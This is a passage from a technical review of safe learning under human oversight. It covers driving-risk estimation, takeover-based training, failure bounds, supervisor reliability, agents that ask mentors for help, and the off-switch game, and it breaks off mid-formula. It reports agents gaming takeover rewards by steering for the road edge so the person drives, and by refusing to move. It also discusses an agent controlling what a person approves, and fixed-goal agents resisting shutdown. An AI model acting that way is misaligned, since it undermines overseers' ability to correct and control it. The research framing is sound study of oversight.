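He used recordings of cars on German motorways. For each test car, he found similar situations in the training data, fitted a model to what those drivers did next, and checked whether the test car stayed within the predicted limits for two seconds. He made the task easier by giving the model the lane each driver was heading for and by ignoring situations unlike any in the training data. A bell curve worked reasonably well for events with a probability of 1% or more, but it was badly wrong below that, and combining up to four bell curves didn't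 help.

Suppose, for example, that cars usually drift sideways by a distance that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 cm, but one driver in 1,000 swerves by 1.5 metres. The swerves raise the overall standard deviation only to about 20.6 cm. A bell curve fitted to all the drivers then gives a chance of about one in a million that a car moves more than a metre, when the real chance is one in 1,000.

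This is a reason for caution about Goodall's filter, which relied on bell curves with permitted risks as low as 0.00001 per step. Goodall found that the predictions broadly followed bell curves in most of the tasks, but a curve can match most of the data and still be wrong about events as rare as one in 100,000. The tasks also involved simulated machines, which may well be more regular than drivers, and an operator's behaviour would add the kind of variation that Cheng measured.

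Methods that don't assume a particular curve need enough data to include the rare events. Cheng found that the smallest risk they could estimate accurately was inversely proportional to the amount of data. If this trend continues, estimating a risk of 1 in 100 million would take trillions of kilometres of driving. For comparison, all the cars and trucks in the United States covered about 5 trillion kilometres in 2018. This is a long extrapolation, but it agrees with a theoretical lower bound on the data needed.

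Testing a finished car requires much less data, because the engineer only has to count failures, not predict them. By the 3/N rule, showing that the risk per two-second period is below 1 in 100 million takes 300 million such periods without a violation. That is 19 years of continuous driving, or about 17 million kilometres at 100 km/h. A fleet could cover that distance, but the result would apply only to the software version tested.

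Redundancy can reduce the burden further. If two independent sensors each miss an obstacle once in 10,000 times, both will miss it only once in 100 million. Cheng considers independence a reasonable assumption for a camera and a laser scanner, but not for two predictions of what a person will do, since the same unexpected swerve could make both wrong. He instead proposes *assume-guarantee contracts*, under which the car guarantees safety as long as other drivers meet loose obligations learned from data, much like the earlier assumption that a driver will brake when necessary.

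## How much safety does a person who can take over provide while an agent learns?

Learned filters are weakest early in training, when they have little data and the agent makes most of its mistakes. A person can compensate by watching the agent and taking over when something looks wrong. Peng, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization*, compare this to a driving lesson, where the student drives and the instructor takes the controls if a crash seems likely. Each takeover may prevent an accident and also gives the agent an example to learn from.

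William Saunders and colleagues tried a simpler version in 2017 with agents learning to play Atari video games. A person watched for about four hours and blocked catastrophic actions, then a classifier trained to imitate those decisions took over. The method prevented all of the simple catastrophes but only reduced the number of more complex ones. The researchers concluded that harder environments would require too much human labour to be practical.

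Blocking an action doesn't show the agent what to do instead. In human-gated DAgger, a method from 2019, the person decides when to take over, and the agent learns to copy what they do. These takeovers can show the agent how to recover from a mistake, which recordings of good driving rarely do. *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (Li, Peng and Zhou, 2022) reports that a simulated car trained to imitate an hour of expert driving reached its destination in only 1% of test episodes.

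### How a takeover trains the agent

Copying the correction ignores half of the information in a takeover, since the person has also rejected what the agent was about to do. Human-AI copilot optimisation (HACO), the method of Li and colleagues, uses both halves. It trains a function Q(s, a) that estimates the value of action a in state s. When the person replaces the agent's action a_n with their own action a_h, training reduces the difference

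Q(s, a_n) − Q(s, a_h).

When the person takes over, the agent lowers the value of the rejected action and raises the value of the correction. An ordinary reinforcement learning update then passes these values back to earlier states, so the agent needs no other reward.

A later method called RLIF uses only the timing of takeovers. It gives a reward of −1 to the agent's last action before each takeover. With a discount factor of 0.9, this penalty counts as −0.9 for the action before that and −0.81 for the one before that. The agent can learn from this even if the person's correction was clumsy.

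Learning from takeovers has an unwanted side effect. If the agent values whatever happens under joint control, it can do well by making the person drive. When Li and colleagues removed the penalty for takeovers, the agent learned to head straight for the edge of the road, and it never reached its destination alone. HACO therefore charges the agent

1 − cos θ

at the start of each takeover, where θ is the angle between the agent's action and the person's. The charge is 0 if both actions point the same way and 2 if they are opposed. A fixed charge of 1 worked badly because people often take over late, when the agent may already be correcting itself. The agent trained with it refused to move at all.

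These methods mostly learn about the states in which the person intervened. A careful person intervenes early, so the agent may get little training in the more dangerous states just ahead. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, address this by predicting where the agent was heading. The program displays the agent's predicted path for the next ten steps, or one second, and the person takes over if the path looks dangerous. The program then assumes that the person would have preferred the same correction in the first L predicted states as well. In each of these states, training reduces

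−ln σ(β·ln[π(a_h)/π(a_n)]),

where π gives the agent's probability of choosing an action, β is a positive constant, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The expression gets smaller as the agent becomes more likely to choose the person's action over its own.

The choice of L matters because a correction goes out of date. Steering left may be correct at one moment and wrong half a second later. In the driving tests, an L of four steps worked best.

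### A bound on failures during training

Li and colleagues prove a limit on how often the person and agent together will fail while the agent learns. With one correction, it is

V ≤ [ε + κ + γεK′/(1 − γ)] / (1 − γ).

V is the expected number of failures, with a failure t steps from now counted as γ^t, where γ is a discount factor just below 1. The person's own error rate, ε, is the highest chance that an action they take is unsafe. The term κ measures the unsafe actions they fail to override. Their *tolerance*, K′, is the size of the range of actions they let the agent take. (The published theorem has ε² in the last term, but the preceding line of the proof gives ε.)

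Suppose γ is 0.99, ε is 0.001 and κ is 0.002. Steering and acceleration each run from −1 to 1, which gives an area of 4, and the person accepts actions in three quarters of that area, so K′ is 3. The bound is then about 30. Failing at every step would give a V of 100, so this is a weak guarantee. The misprinted version would give 0.33, which makes the guarantee look much stronger.

A simpler argument gives a better bound. At each step, the pair can fail only if the person acts unsafely or lets an unsafe action through. The chance of failure is therefore at most ε + κ per step, and

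V ≤ (ε + κ)/(1 − γ),

which is 0.3 in the example. Tolerance no longer needs its own term, because a tolerant supervisor adds risk only by letting unsafe actions through, and κ already counts those. Without discounting, the same rates allow up to 90 failures in 30,000 steps.

The proof also has a gap because it defines κ as the size of the range of unsafe actions the person overlooks, not the chance that the agent chooses one. Suppose the person overlooks a dangerous band of steering commands 0.02 wide, so κ is 0.02. An agent that steers at random between −1 and 1 lands in that band 1% of the time, but one that always chooses a command inside it lands there every time. HACO penalises takeovers but not collisions, so training could push the agent towards such a band. To close the gap, κ has to be the probability that the agent acts unsafely and the person misses it, and the limit has to hold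 for every policy the agent passes through in training.

An earlier bound by Peng and colleagues avoids κ by using a trained driving program as the supervisor. This program assigns a probability to every action and overrides the agent when the probability is below a threshold η. The bound is

V ≤ ε/(1 − γ) × [1 + 1/η + γK′/(1 − γ)].

A higher threshold makes the supervisor stricter and the bound smaller. The bound is also proportional to ε, so a supervisor who never errs would allow no failures. In the experiments, weaker supervising programs led to more violations during training. A human supervisor can't state a probability for every possible action, so the later bound needs κ.

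### What happens when the supervisor is slow

Neither formula has a term for delay. The proofs assume the supervisor judges each action before the machine carries it out. A program can do that, but a person watching a car that acts ten times a second can only react to what they see it doing. If they react too late, the unsafe action counts as missed in the bound, so κ rises.

Delay can also break the assumption about ε, which has to hold in every state. The car from the first section travels at 20 metres per second and needs 25 metres to stop. A person who takes one second to respond must therefore notice the danger at least 45 metres from the wall, and a person who takes three seconds must notice it at least 85 metres away. If they notice it any later, the car is already outside the safe set when they take over.

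### Violations in the driving experiments

Most of the measurements come from MetaDrive, a driving simulator that generates roads with traffic and obstacles. The table covers tests supervised by real people. Success means that the trained agent reaches the destination without help.

| Study | Training steps | Steps driven by the person | Violations in training | Violations per 1,000 steps | Success |
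|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues, one map | 15,000 | A small part | 6.1 | 0.4 | 90% |
| Li and colleagues (HACO) | 30,000 | 28% | 30.1 | 1.0 | 83% |
| Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Learning to Mastery* | 50,000 | 30% | 32.1 | 0.6 | 83% |

The studies used different roads, so small differences between the rows mean little. Li, Peng and Zhou emphasise that an ordinary reinforcement learning agent with a similar success rate had about 2,770 violations in training, roughly 90 times as many as HACO. But that agent trained for a million steps, so it had 2.8 violations per 1,000 steps, compared with 1.0 for HACO. HACO had fewer violations mostly because it learned in fewer steps, and only partly because the person protected it at each moment. At ten steps a second, the supervised car still hit something about once every 100 seconds.

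Li, Wang and colleagues also recorded a person driving alone for 50,000 steps, with 23 violations. The person and the learning agent together had 32, about 40% more. This fits the bound, since a supervisor with a noticeable error rate can't reduce the total to zero.

The same group then trained a real vehicle on campus roads at Tianjin University, with a person ready to take over. Takeovers were frequent at first and became rarer as the vehicle learned, but jumped again at around 50,000 steps, when the researchers introduced pedestrians, cyclists and other traffic. By 80,000 steps the vehicle could complete its route alone. The study does not report how many violations occurred on the road, so it shows that such training is practical but not how safe it was.

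Predicting the agent's path raised the success rate and reduced how much the person had to drive. In MetaDrive tests with a real supervisor and only 10,000 steps, the agents trained by Cai and colleagues succeeded 76% of the time, and the person drove for 29% of the steps. With proxy value propagation, an earlier method that labels corrections +1 and rejected actions −1, agents succeeded 46% of the time, and the person drove for 49% of the steps. Cai and colleagues also prove a limit on how much worse the agent performs than the person, but not on how often it fails in training.

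How the supervisor intervenes also matters. HACO's success rate fell from 83% to 40% when the person took over less often but for longer each time. The agents also drove rather timidly, because people usually rescue a car by slowing it down.

### Simulated supervisors

Many of the published results come from tests in which no person took over. Peng and colleagues used the trained driving program in their main experiments and added a small trial with a person. Cai and colleagues tested their robot arm tasks only with trained programs, which took over when the predicted path scored too low. These programs make experiments cheap and repeatable, but unlike a person, they check every step and never get tired, so the results provide little evidence about ε and κ for a human supervisor.

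Xue, An and Yan, in *Policy Optimization under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy*, instead made conditions harder for real people. Their participants were students with little or no experience of MetaDrive, and the program added random control delays and sped up the simulation. Agents trained with proxy value propagation had a success rate of 17% after 20,000 steps, compared with 80% after 50,000 steps in the study by Li, Wang and colleagues. The number of steps and the roads also differed, but the gap suggests that results from a practised supervisor may not carry over to an ordinary one.

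### Letting software do some of the supervising

Xue and colleagues wanted to spare people from watching all the time, so they added a second agent, the *gating agent*, which monitors the learning agent and requests a takeover when it predicts trouble. The person drives for a few steps, then reports whether the request was justified and whether this takeover went better than the last one. The gating agent learns from these answers. The learning agent gets a reward of −1 for the action before each takeover and doesn't copy the person.

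With the same kind of novice participants, this method had 51 violations in training, compared with 64 for proxy value propagation, and its agents succeeded 40% of the time. People were watching or driving for 39.5% of the steps instead of all of them. Because this figure includes watching, it isn't comparable with the takeover shares in the table. On a five-point scale, participants rated the concentration required at 1.6, compared with 4.5 for proxy value propagation, and their anxiety at 2.0, compared with 3.5.

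It is a real improvement for the people involved, but 51 violations in 20,000 steps is still about 2.6 per 1,000. It also relies on the gating agent to notice danger, and if that agent fails to ask for help, there may be nobody watching. A later section covers agents with proofs about when they must ask for help.

Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene++*, let software make most of the corrections too. On a real robot arm, their system chooses among three controllers: the learning agent, a controller that steers the arm back towards a recorded successful movement, and a program that plans simple movements from the estimated positions of objects. The system learns which controller works best in each situation. It also makes the learning agent work alone at regular intervals, because otherwise a reliable helper could stay in control and the agent's progress could go unnoticed.

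Across five tasks, including inserting a USB plug and folding a towel, the trained agents succeeded 89.7% of the time, and a person controlled the arm for 0.77% of the training steps. With HIL-SERL, an established method in which a person makes the corrections, the agents succeeded 83.7% of the time, and the person controlled 54% of the steps. The agents still needed correction without HIL-SERL, as the helpers and the person together controlled 56% of the steps. On one task, the learning agent's share of control rose from 36% to 91% as it improved.

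Without the planning program, the agents failed every trial on the two tasks where Lin and colleagues tested removing it. The engineers' work on the program therefore replaced some of the supervisor's. The person still served as the safety override, mainly to stop unsafe movements early in training. The 0.77% figure covers only the time the person spent in control and leaves out the rest of the time they had to pay attention. Lin and colleagues did not count safety violations.

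### How reliably do people take over?

People are inconsistent about when to step in, even when they see the same failure again. In *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) showed two operators 100 videos of a robot failing at various tasks. Each operator watched every video five times and marked when they would intervene. More than half of the timings differed by over ten frames, or a third of a second. For one operator, 13% differed by more than 3.3 seconds. The operators were watching recordings, so they couldn't damage a robot and only had to press a button at the right time.

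Their training method, GAINS, allows for this inconsistency. It learns the spread of each action's possible results rather than their average, and judges the action mainly by the worse ones. Suppose one action leads to success, worth 10, half the time and to a takeover, worth −1, the other half, while a second action always gives 4. An ordinary agent chooses the first action because its average is 4.5. But over the worst 70% of results, the first action averages about 2.1 and the second still averages 4, so GAINS chooses the second.

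In a simulated task of arranging boxes, GAINS succeeded 94% of the time, 44 percentage points more than RLIF. Removing its cautious choice of actions led to an average of 28 more safety violations during training. In these simulations, people decided when to intervene, but trained programs made the corrections. On two tasks with real robot arms, where people did both, GAINS reached a success rate of over 90% within an hour. The method makes the agent less sensitive to badly timed interventions, but it can't make a late takeover happen sooner.

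People also become less attentive over time. In a 1948 experiment, Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a moving pointer for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more of them after the first half hour. The driving experiments hardly test this effect because their sessions were short. Sessions lasted about an hour in Li, Peng and Zhou's study and at most 30 minutes in the study by Xue and colleagues, and participants in both then rested for at least three hours. Someone who supervises an agent for a full working day may perform much worse.

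Supervision gets harder as the agent improves, because the supervisor has less to do. Suppose a beginner agent acts unsafely in 5% of steps and its alert supervisor misses 1% of those cases. The chance of an uncorrected unsafe action is 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005 per step. Later the agent acts unsafely in only 0.1% of steps, but the bored supervisor misses half of them, so the chance is still 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.0005. The pair is no safer, even though the agent acts unsafely 50 times less often. These numbers are invented, but the month-long driving studies described earlier suggest a similar pattern. The Tesla drivers in those studies had reminders, whereas the supervisor of a learning agent often has to notice danger unaided.

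### What a right to take over guarantees

A person's right to take over does not by itself provide a worst-case safety guarantee, because the person may not notice a danger or act in time. It can support a model-based guarantee if someone has established limits on ε and κ for the specific supervisor, speed and number of preceding uneventful hours.

Such limits are hard to measure. By the 3/N rule, showing with 95% confidence that a supervisor misses fewer than one danger in 1,000 would take about 3,000 staged dangers with no misses. Staging dangers often enough to finish the test would also keep the supervisor more alert than usual. The violation counts in the experiments above can't replace this test because they combine the supervisor's misses with the agent's mistakes.

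A designer can ask less of the supervisor by passing both the supervisor's and the agent's commands through a safety filter. The filter handles dangers that develop faster than a person can respond, such as a car braking ahead. The supervisor can then concentrate on slower mistakes that the filter has no rule for, such as a delivery robot heading into the wrong building.

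## When should an agent ask for help, and how often must it?

A person supervising an agent has to notice danger in time. If the agent asks for help instead, the person doesn't have to watch constantly, but the agent has to recognise when it shouldn't act alone. Several researchers have worked out how often it must ask, starting from a problem that no agent can solve without help.

### The Heaven or Hell problem

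Suppose an agent faces two actions it has never tried. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing the agent can observe shows which is which. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. The agent can find out only by making a choice it can't undo. If it chooses wrongly, its regret grows by the same amount at every later step, so its average regret never falls.

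Most regret guarantees avoid this problem by assuming that the agent can recover from any mistake. Some methods return the agent to its starting point after each episode, as the program that learned to switch between a driver and a machine did every ten steps. Others assume the agent can get from any state to any other. A less obvious approach is to compare the agent with the reference policy only in the states the agent has reached. By that measure, an agent in Hell incurs no regret, because every action there is equally bad.

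Under any of these assumptions, trying everything is a reasonable way to learn. A *trap* is a state that permanently lowers the reward an agent can get. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) points out that many algorithms with good regret bounds eventually enter every trap they encounter, which would be unacceptable for a surgical robot or a spacecraft.

A mentor can show the agent which action is safe before the agent tries any. An agent that always asks is as safe as its mentor but saves the mentor no work, so researchers look for agents that need to ask less and less often.

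### Measuring the chance of catastrophe

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) defines a catastrophe as any irreparable harm. At each step, the agent sees a description x of its situation and either acts or asks a mentor for help. The payoff μ(x, y) of taking action y is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. The chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run is therefore the product of the payoffs. For example, payoffs of 0.99, 0.9 and 1 give a chance of about 0.89.

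The regret after T steps is

R = ∏ μ(x, mentor's action) − ∏ μ(x, agent's action),

where each product runs over all T steps. If the mentor would avoid catastrophe with probability 0.99 and the agent does so with probability 0.95, the regret is 0.04. Plaut, Zhu and Russell want this total to approach zero for long runs. An ordinary guarantee covers only the average per step, which can approach zero despite a fatal mistake.

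The agent never observes the payoffs, since in real life people see whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's answers, so it needs some way to apply an answer to a new situation. The paper assumes *local generalisation*, which means that what is safe in one situation is nearly safe in a similar one:

|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L·‖x − x′‖.

Here π(x) is the mentor's action in situation x, ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the two situations, and L is a constant. Suppose a doctor has shown the agent what to do about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray, and L is 0.1 per millimetre. Doing the same for a 3.1 mm spot then adds at most 0.01 to the chance of catastrophe. If the danger jumps between 3 mm and 3.1 mm, the distance between the two spots has to be defined as large. The agent doesn't need to know L, but it needs to measure how far a situation is from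 those it has asked about.

### Why a mentor isn't enough

Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that even with a perfect mentor and local generalisation, an agent's chance of causing a catastrophe approaches 1 in some cases if the share of steps on which it asks for help falls to zero as runs get longer.

The proof describes each situation by a number between 0 and 1 and divides that range into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is completely safe and the other is slightly risky. The safe action varies independently from section to section, so the agent learns nothing about one section from an answer in another. The risky action is harmless at the edges of a section and most dangerous in the middle, where the chance of catastrophe is L/(2f) for f sections. The proof uses enough sections that the agent cannot ask about all of them, but few enough that the risk of each mistake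 is not negligible.

For example, suppose L is 1 and the agent asks 1,000 times in a million steps divided into 10,000 sections. It doesn't ask in at least 9,000 of them, so it has to guess on about 900,000 steps and is wrong on about 450,000. Each wrong guess carries an average catastrophe risk of 1 in 40,000. The agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is about e^(−450,000/40,000) = e^(−11.25), or 1 in 77,000, although the mentor would certainly have avoided it.

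### Asking on unfamiliar ground

The mentor in this proof follows no pattern, so the agent can't learn one. To get a positive result, Plaut, Zhu and Russell assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the *VC dimension*, which for policies with two actions is the largest number of situations for which the class can produce every combination of actions. The rule "brake if the obstacle is closer than c metres", with c unknown, has a VC dimension of 1, because no value of c makes the car brake for the farther of two obstacles but not for the nearer one.

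A finite VC dimension is enough if the situations are reasonably spread out. If an adversary can choose each situation exactly, the theorem requires a finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter condition that even the braking rule does not meet.

The algorithm combines a standard learner called Hedge with a check on distance. Hedge gives each candidate policy a weight and usually picks one at random in proportion to the weights. It also asks the mentor at random moments and lowers the weight of every policy that would have answered differently. This limits how many mistakes the agent makes.

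The agent then looks for the nearest recorded situation in which the mentor took the action the agent is about to take. If that situation is farther away than a set threshold, the agent asks for help. Otherwise it acts, and by local generalisation a mistake adds at most L times the threshold to the risk.

Let n be the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that the regret is at most of order

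T^(−1/(2n+1))·log T

and the number of queries at most of order

T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)),

leaving out other factors, including a logarithm in the second bound. For a million steps and n = 1, the agent asks at random on 10% of steps and uses a threshold of 0.0001. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it makes about 100 mistakes that each add 0.0001 to the risk, for a regret of 0.01. The table shows what happens with more dimensions.

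| Dimensions n | Regret in a million steps | Queries in a million steps | Steps needed for a regret of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 100,000 | 10^6 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 250,000 | 10^10 |
| 5 | 0.28 | 530,000 | 10^22 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 720,000 | 10^42 |

The number of queries needed rises so quickly with dimension because a new situation is less likely to be close to one the agent has already asked about. About ten queries, spaced 0.1 apart, cover a line of length 1, but covering a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 at the same spacing takes about ten billion. At ten steps a second, 10^42 steps would take far longer than the age of the universe.

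The logarithm weakens the bounds further. For a million steps it is about 14, which raises the regret bound for n = 1 to 0.14. For n = 10 the bound exceeds 1, so it does not limit a probability. These are worst cases, and an engineer may be able to reduce n by describing each situation with only the numbers that matter for safety, but local generalisation then has to hold for that shorter description.

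Total regret is smaller for longer runs because the designer chooses the threshold to suit the planned length, which makes an agent built for a longer run more cautious from the first step. Risk still accumulates within any one run.

### Earning reward when mistakes are permanent

An agent usually has to do a task as well as avoid catastrophe. Plaut, Zhu and Russell left open whether an agent could learn to earn high reward in an MDP with irreversible steps and only one attempt, while asking for help less and less often. Plaut and colleagues later proved that it can, under similar assumptions, even with infinitely many states.

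Regret here is the difference between the mentor's and the agent's expected total reward when both start from the same state. If the mentor reaches Heaven and the agent ends up in Hell, the agent's regret therefore includes all the reward it misses afterwards.

The agent uses the same distance check, which the later paper shows can be added to any suitable standard learner. The main new step in the proof connects avoiding catastrophe with earning reward. If the agent's chance of ending up somewhere worse than the mentor would is at most δ, and each step earns at most 1, the agent loses at most about T·δ in reward. The formal bound on this loss is about T times the bound on catastrophe regret.

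The resulting bounds on regret and queries are both of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), again leaving out logarithms and constants. For a million steps and n = 1, each bound is about 32,000, so the agent loses an average of 0.03 reward per step and asks on about 3% of steps. For n = 10, each bound is about 530,000, so the agent may ask on more than half the steps and still lose more than half the reward.

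Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It requires a perfect measure of distance, which amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and nobody has one. Their agent also begins with no data, and they suggest that starting with recordings of the mentor could greatly reduce the number of queries.

### Reasoning about possible worlds

Two earlier approaches use Bayes' rule instead of distance. The agent keeps a list of possible worlds, updates their probabilities as it learns, and asks for help when the plausible ones differ in what is safe.

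Kosoy's agent has a finite list of hypotheses, each describing how the world works and how the mentor, whom Kosoy calls an advisor, behaves. The advisor never enters a trap, so any action it might take is safe. In every state, it also has at least a small chance of taking the best long-term action.

The agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis it still considers plausible. If not, it lets the advisor act. In the Heaven or Hell problem, the agent would delegate the first choice and watch the advisor go to Heaven.

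For a planning horizon of H steps, Kosoy proves that the regret is of order H^(3/4) and the number of requests for help is of order H^(1/4). Ignoring constants, a horizon of a million steps gives a regret of about 32,000 with about 32 requests. The number of requests is low partly because of the strong assumptions that the world has finitely many states and that the agent's hypotheses include the true one. The constants also matter, since the regret bound grows with the number of hypotheses to the power 3/2. With ten hypotheses, that factor is about 32, which raises the bound to about a million, the largest loss possible.

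Kosoy's agent approaches the best possible performance even if its advisor takes the best action 10% of the time and safe but unproductive actions the rest of the time. In this respect the result is stronger than that of Plaut and colleagues, whose agent is guaranteed only to do nearly as well as its mentor.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) allows an infinite list of possible worlds. The agent takes the most probable worlds until their combined probability reaches β, say 95%, and chooses the policy with the best worst-case reward among them. To decide whether to ask for help, it draws a possible world and a model of the mentor at random from its beliefs. It asks for help when the mentor would earn sufficiently more reward in that world than the agent's own worst-case reward, or when that worst-case reward is zero.

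Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of asking falls to zero. Their main safety result is that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause a given event, as long as a program could detect that event within certain limits on time and memory.

The proof imagines a twin of the real world that is identical until the event happens and gives zero reward forever afterwards. As long as the event hasn't happened, nothing the agent sees can distinguish the twin from the real world. If β is high enough, the twin stays among the worlds the agent considers, and any action that causes the event has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then chooses something else or asks the mentor. The chance that it breaks the precedent is at most

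(1 − β)/w,

where w is the probability the agent gave the twin at the start. If w is 0.001, keeping this chance below 1% requires β = 0.99999.

This proof doesn't require anyone to define the catastrophe in advance, or the mentor to recognise it. Cohen and Hutter note that a supervisor may fail to spot a dangerous sequence of actions even if they would never carry it out themselves, so a mentor who acts well is more useful here than one who must decide when to take over. However, the theorem applies equally to good events, so a very pessimistic robot that has never seen anyone open a fire door might not open one in a fire. There is also no bound on how long the agent takes to match its mentor, and the calculations are feasible only for very simple sets of possible worlds.

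### Robots that ask which bowl

Practical systems offer weaker guarantees. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, which lets a robot ask when an instruction is ambiguous. For example, if someone says "place the bowl in the microwave" when a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter, a wrong guess could start a fire.

A language model proposes four possible next steps, the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and the model scores all five. The robot keeps every option that scores above a threshold, which conformal prediction sets from 400 labelled scenarios so that the right option passes at the required rate. If the threshold is 0.2 and the plastic and metal bowls score 0.55 and 0.35, both pass and the robot asks for help. If they score 0.9 and 0.05, only the plastic bowl passes, so the robot uses it. For tasks with several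 steps, the calibration uses the lowest score in each sequence, so the guarantee covers the whole task.

In one test, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a simulated person's tastes. The target success rate was 75%, and the robot completed 74% of the tasks, compared with 38% without help. It asked for help on 58% of steps and at least once in 92% of trials. In a kitchen test with a target of 85%, the robot chose a correct plan 87% of the time but completed only 76% of the tasks. The guarantee assumes the robot can carry out whatever plan it chooses.

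*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that KnowNo's guarantee has the usual limits of conformal prediction. The guarantee also counts putting a metal bowl in the microwave the same as putting an apple in the wrong bin, so a system that fails 15% of the time could meet its target and still be unsafe.

*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) addresses plans the robot can't carry out. The robot samples ten possible movements and uses a learned model to predict the result of each. A vision-language model describes these results in words and compares them with the instruction. If one suitable movement remains after calibration, the robot carries it out. If several options remain, the robot asks a question. If only "none of the above" remains, the robot asks the person to guide the arm, and the system later learns from the correction.

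The table shows the average share of steps on which people had to help, compared with two older methods. In one, people watched and took over when they saw fit. In the other, the robot asked for help when several copies of its policy disagreed.

| Task | Yuan and colleagues | Person decides | Policies disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a cup in a bin | 6% | 10% | 16% |
| Inserting a block | 5% | 6% | 26% |
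| Placing a nut on a peg (simulated) | 5.8% | 20% | 27% |

The first column counts each question as one step. The second leaves out the time people spent watching, so the figures probably understate how much effort the new method saves. The method's guarantee still depends on accurate descriptions of the predicted results. Yuan and colleagues recalibrate the system each time they retrain the robot.

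### Is the mentor safe, and will they answer?

All these results depend on people giving correct answers. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain* (2026) criticises KnowNo for assuming that they always do, and tries to generate questions that are easier to answer. The kitchen robot asked for help in 67% of trials. If people had answered 5% of those questions wrongly, its failure rate could have risen by about 3 percentage points.

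When a mistake can be catastrophic, the mentor has to be extremely reliable, since an agent with almost no regret is still only about as safe as its mentor. To have a 99% chance of getting through a million steps safely, a mentor can have a risk of catastrophe of only about 1 in 100 million per step. By Cheng's estimate, ordinary drivers achieve that over two-second periods, but they have been watching the road continuously. A mentor who answers a sudden request has less context and mostly sees unusual cases, which are probably the hardest. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that it may be better to avoid an application if no mentor for it is nearly always safe.

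The theorems also assume that the mentor answers before the agent's next step. They limit the total number of requests in a run but not how many arrive at once, which matters when one team supports a fleet of agents.

On 20 December 2025, a power failure in San Francisco switched off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's driverless taxis can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm that this is safe. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and the delayed answers added to the congestion. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major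 Power Failure* (2025) reports that Waymo promised to improve how its software handles outages.

A small excess of requests can cause a long queue. Suppose 50 people answer requests from a fleet of cars and take 30 seconds on each, so together they can answer 100 a minute. If 120 requests arrive each minute, 600 cars will be waiting after half an hour, and the last will wait six minutes. Agents that ask only in unfamiliar situations are especially likely to cause such queues, because the same unfamiliar event can affect every car at once.

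Late help can also teach an agent less. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) notes that an expert who takes over late may show the agent how to recover from a large error but not how to correct it early.

An agent with no mentor to ask may be able to abstain instead. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent that can abstain, which earns a reward of zero, or act, which earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. Their agent acts only in situations close enough to familiar ones, and they prove that its average regret falls to zero if the situations keep coming from the same distribution. They also prove that no agent can guarantee this if every situation is very unfamiliar.

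The proof assumes that abstaining is always safe. Stopping caused problems in San Francisco, where some robotaxis blocked others, according to a comment published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. A robot arm can usually hold still until somebody answers, but a moving car has to ask well before it reaches an unfamiliar junction, or have a fallback policy that keeps it safe for as long as the answer might take.

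## Do the guarantees carry over to agents built on language models?

An agent built on a language model works by producing text, including *tool calls*, which are structured requests for other software to do something, such as send an email, delete a file or buy a train ticket. A person and such an agent can share control of an email account as a driver and a co-pilot share control of a car, but most of the proofs so far rely on things this setting lacks.

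For an agent built on a language model, the state includes the conversation, the contents of files and whatever the recipient of an email already knows. Nobody has an equation that predicts the next state from a command, so a safety filter usually can't simulate a backup plan. It is also hard to define harm as a set of failure states, because deleting a file may be routine on one computer and a disaster on another. If the person sees only the actions the agent submits for approval, the agent may also choose whether the person gets a say.

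### Would an agent let a person switch it off?

An agent with a fixed goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it can't reach the goal once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies when an agent would let a person switch it off. In the game, a robot considering an action can take it without consulting the person, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the person, but it is unsure what that is.

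Suppose the robot believes that an action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average. If the person always chooses correctly, waiting is worth 6 on average, because the person blocks the action whenever it is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is never worse with such a person, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

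If the person chooses wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth

6(1 − e) − 4e = 6 − 10e,

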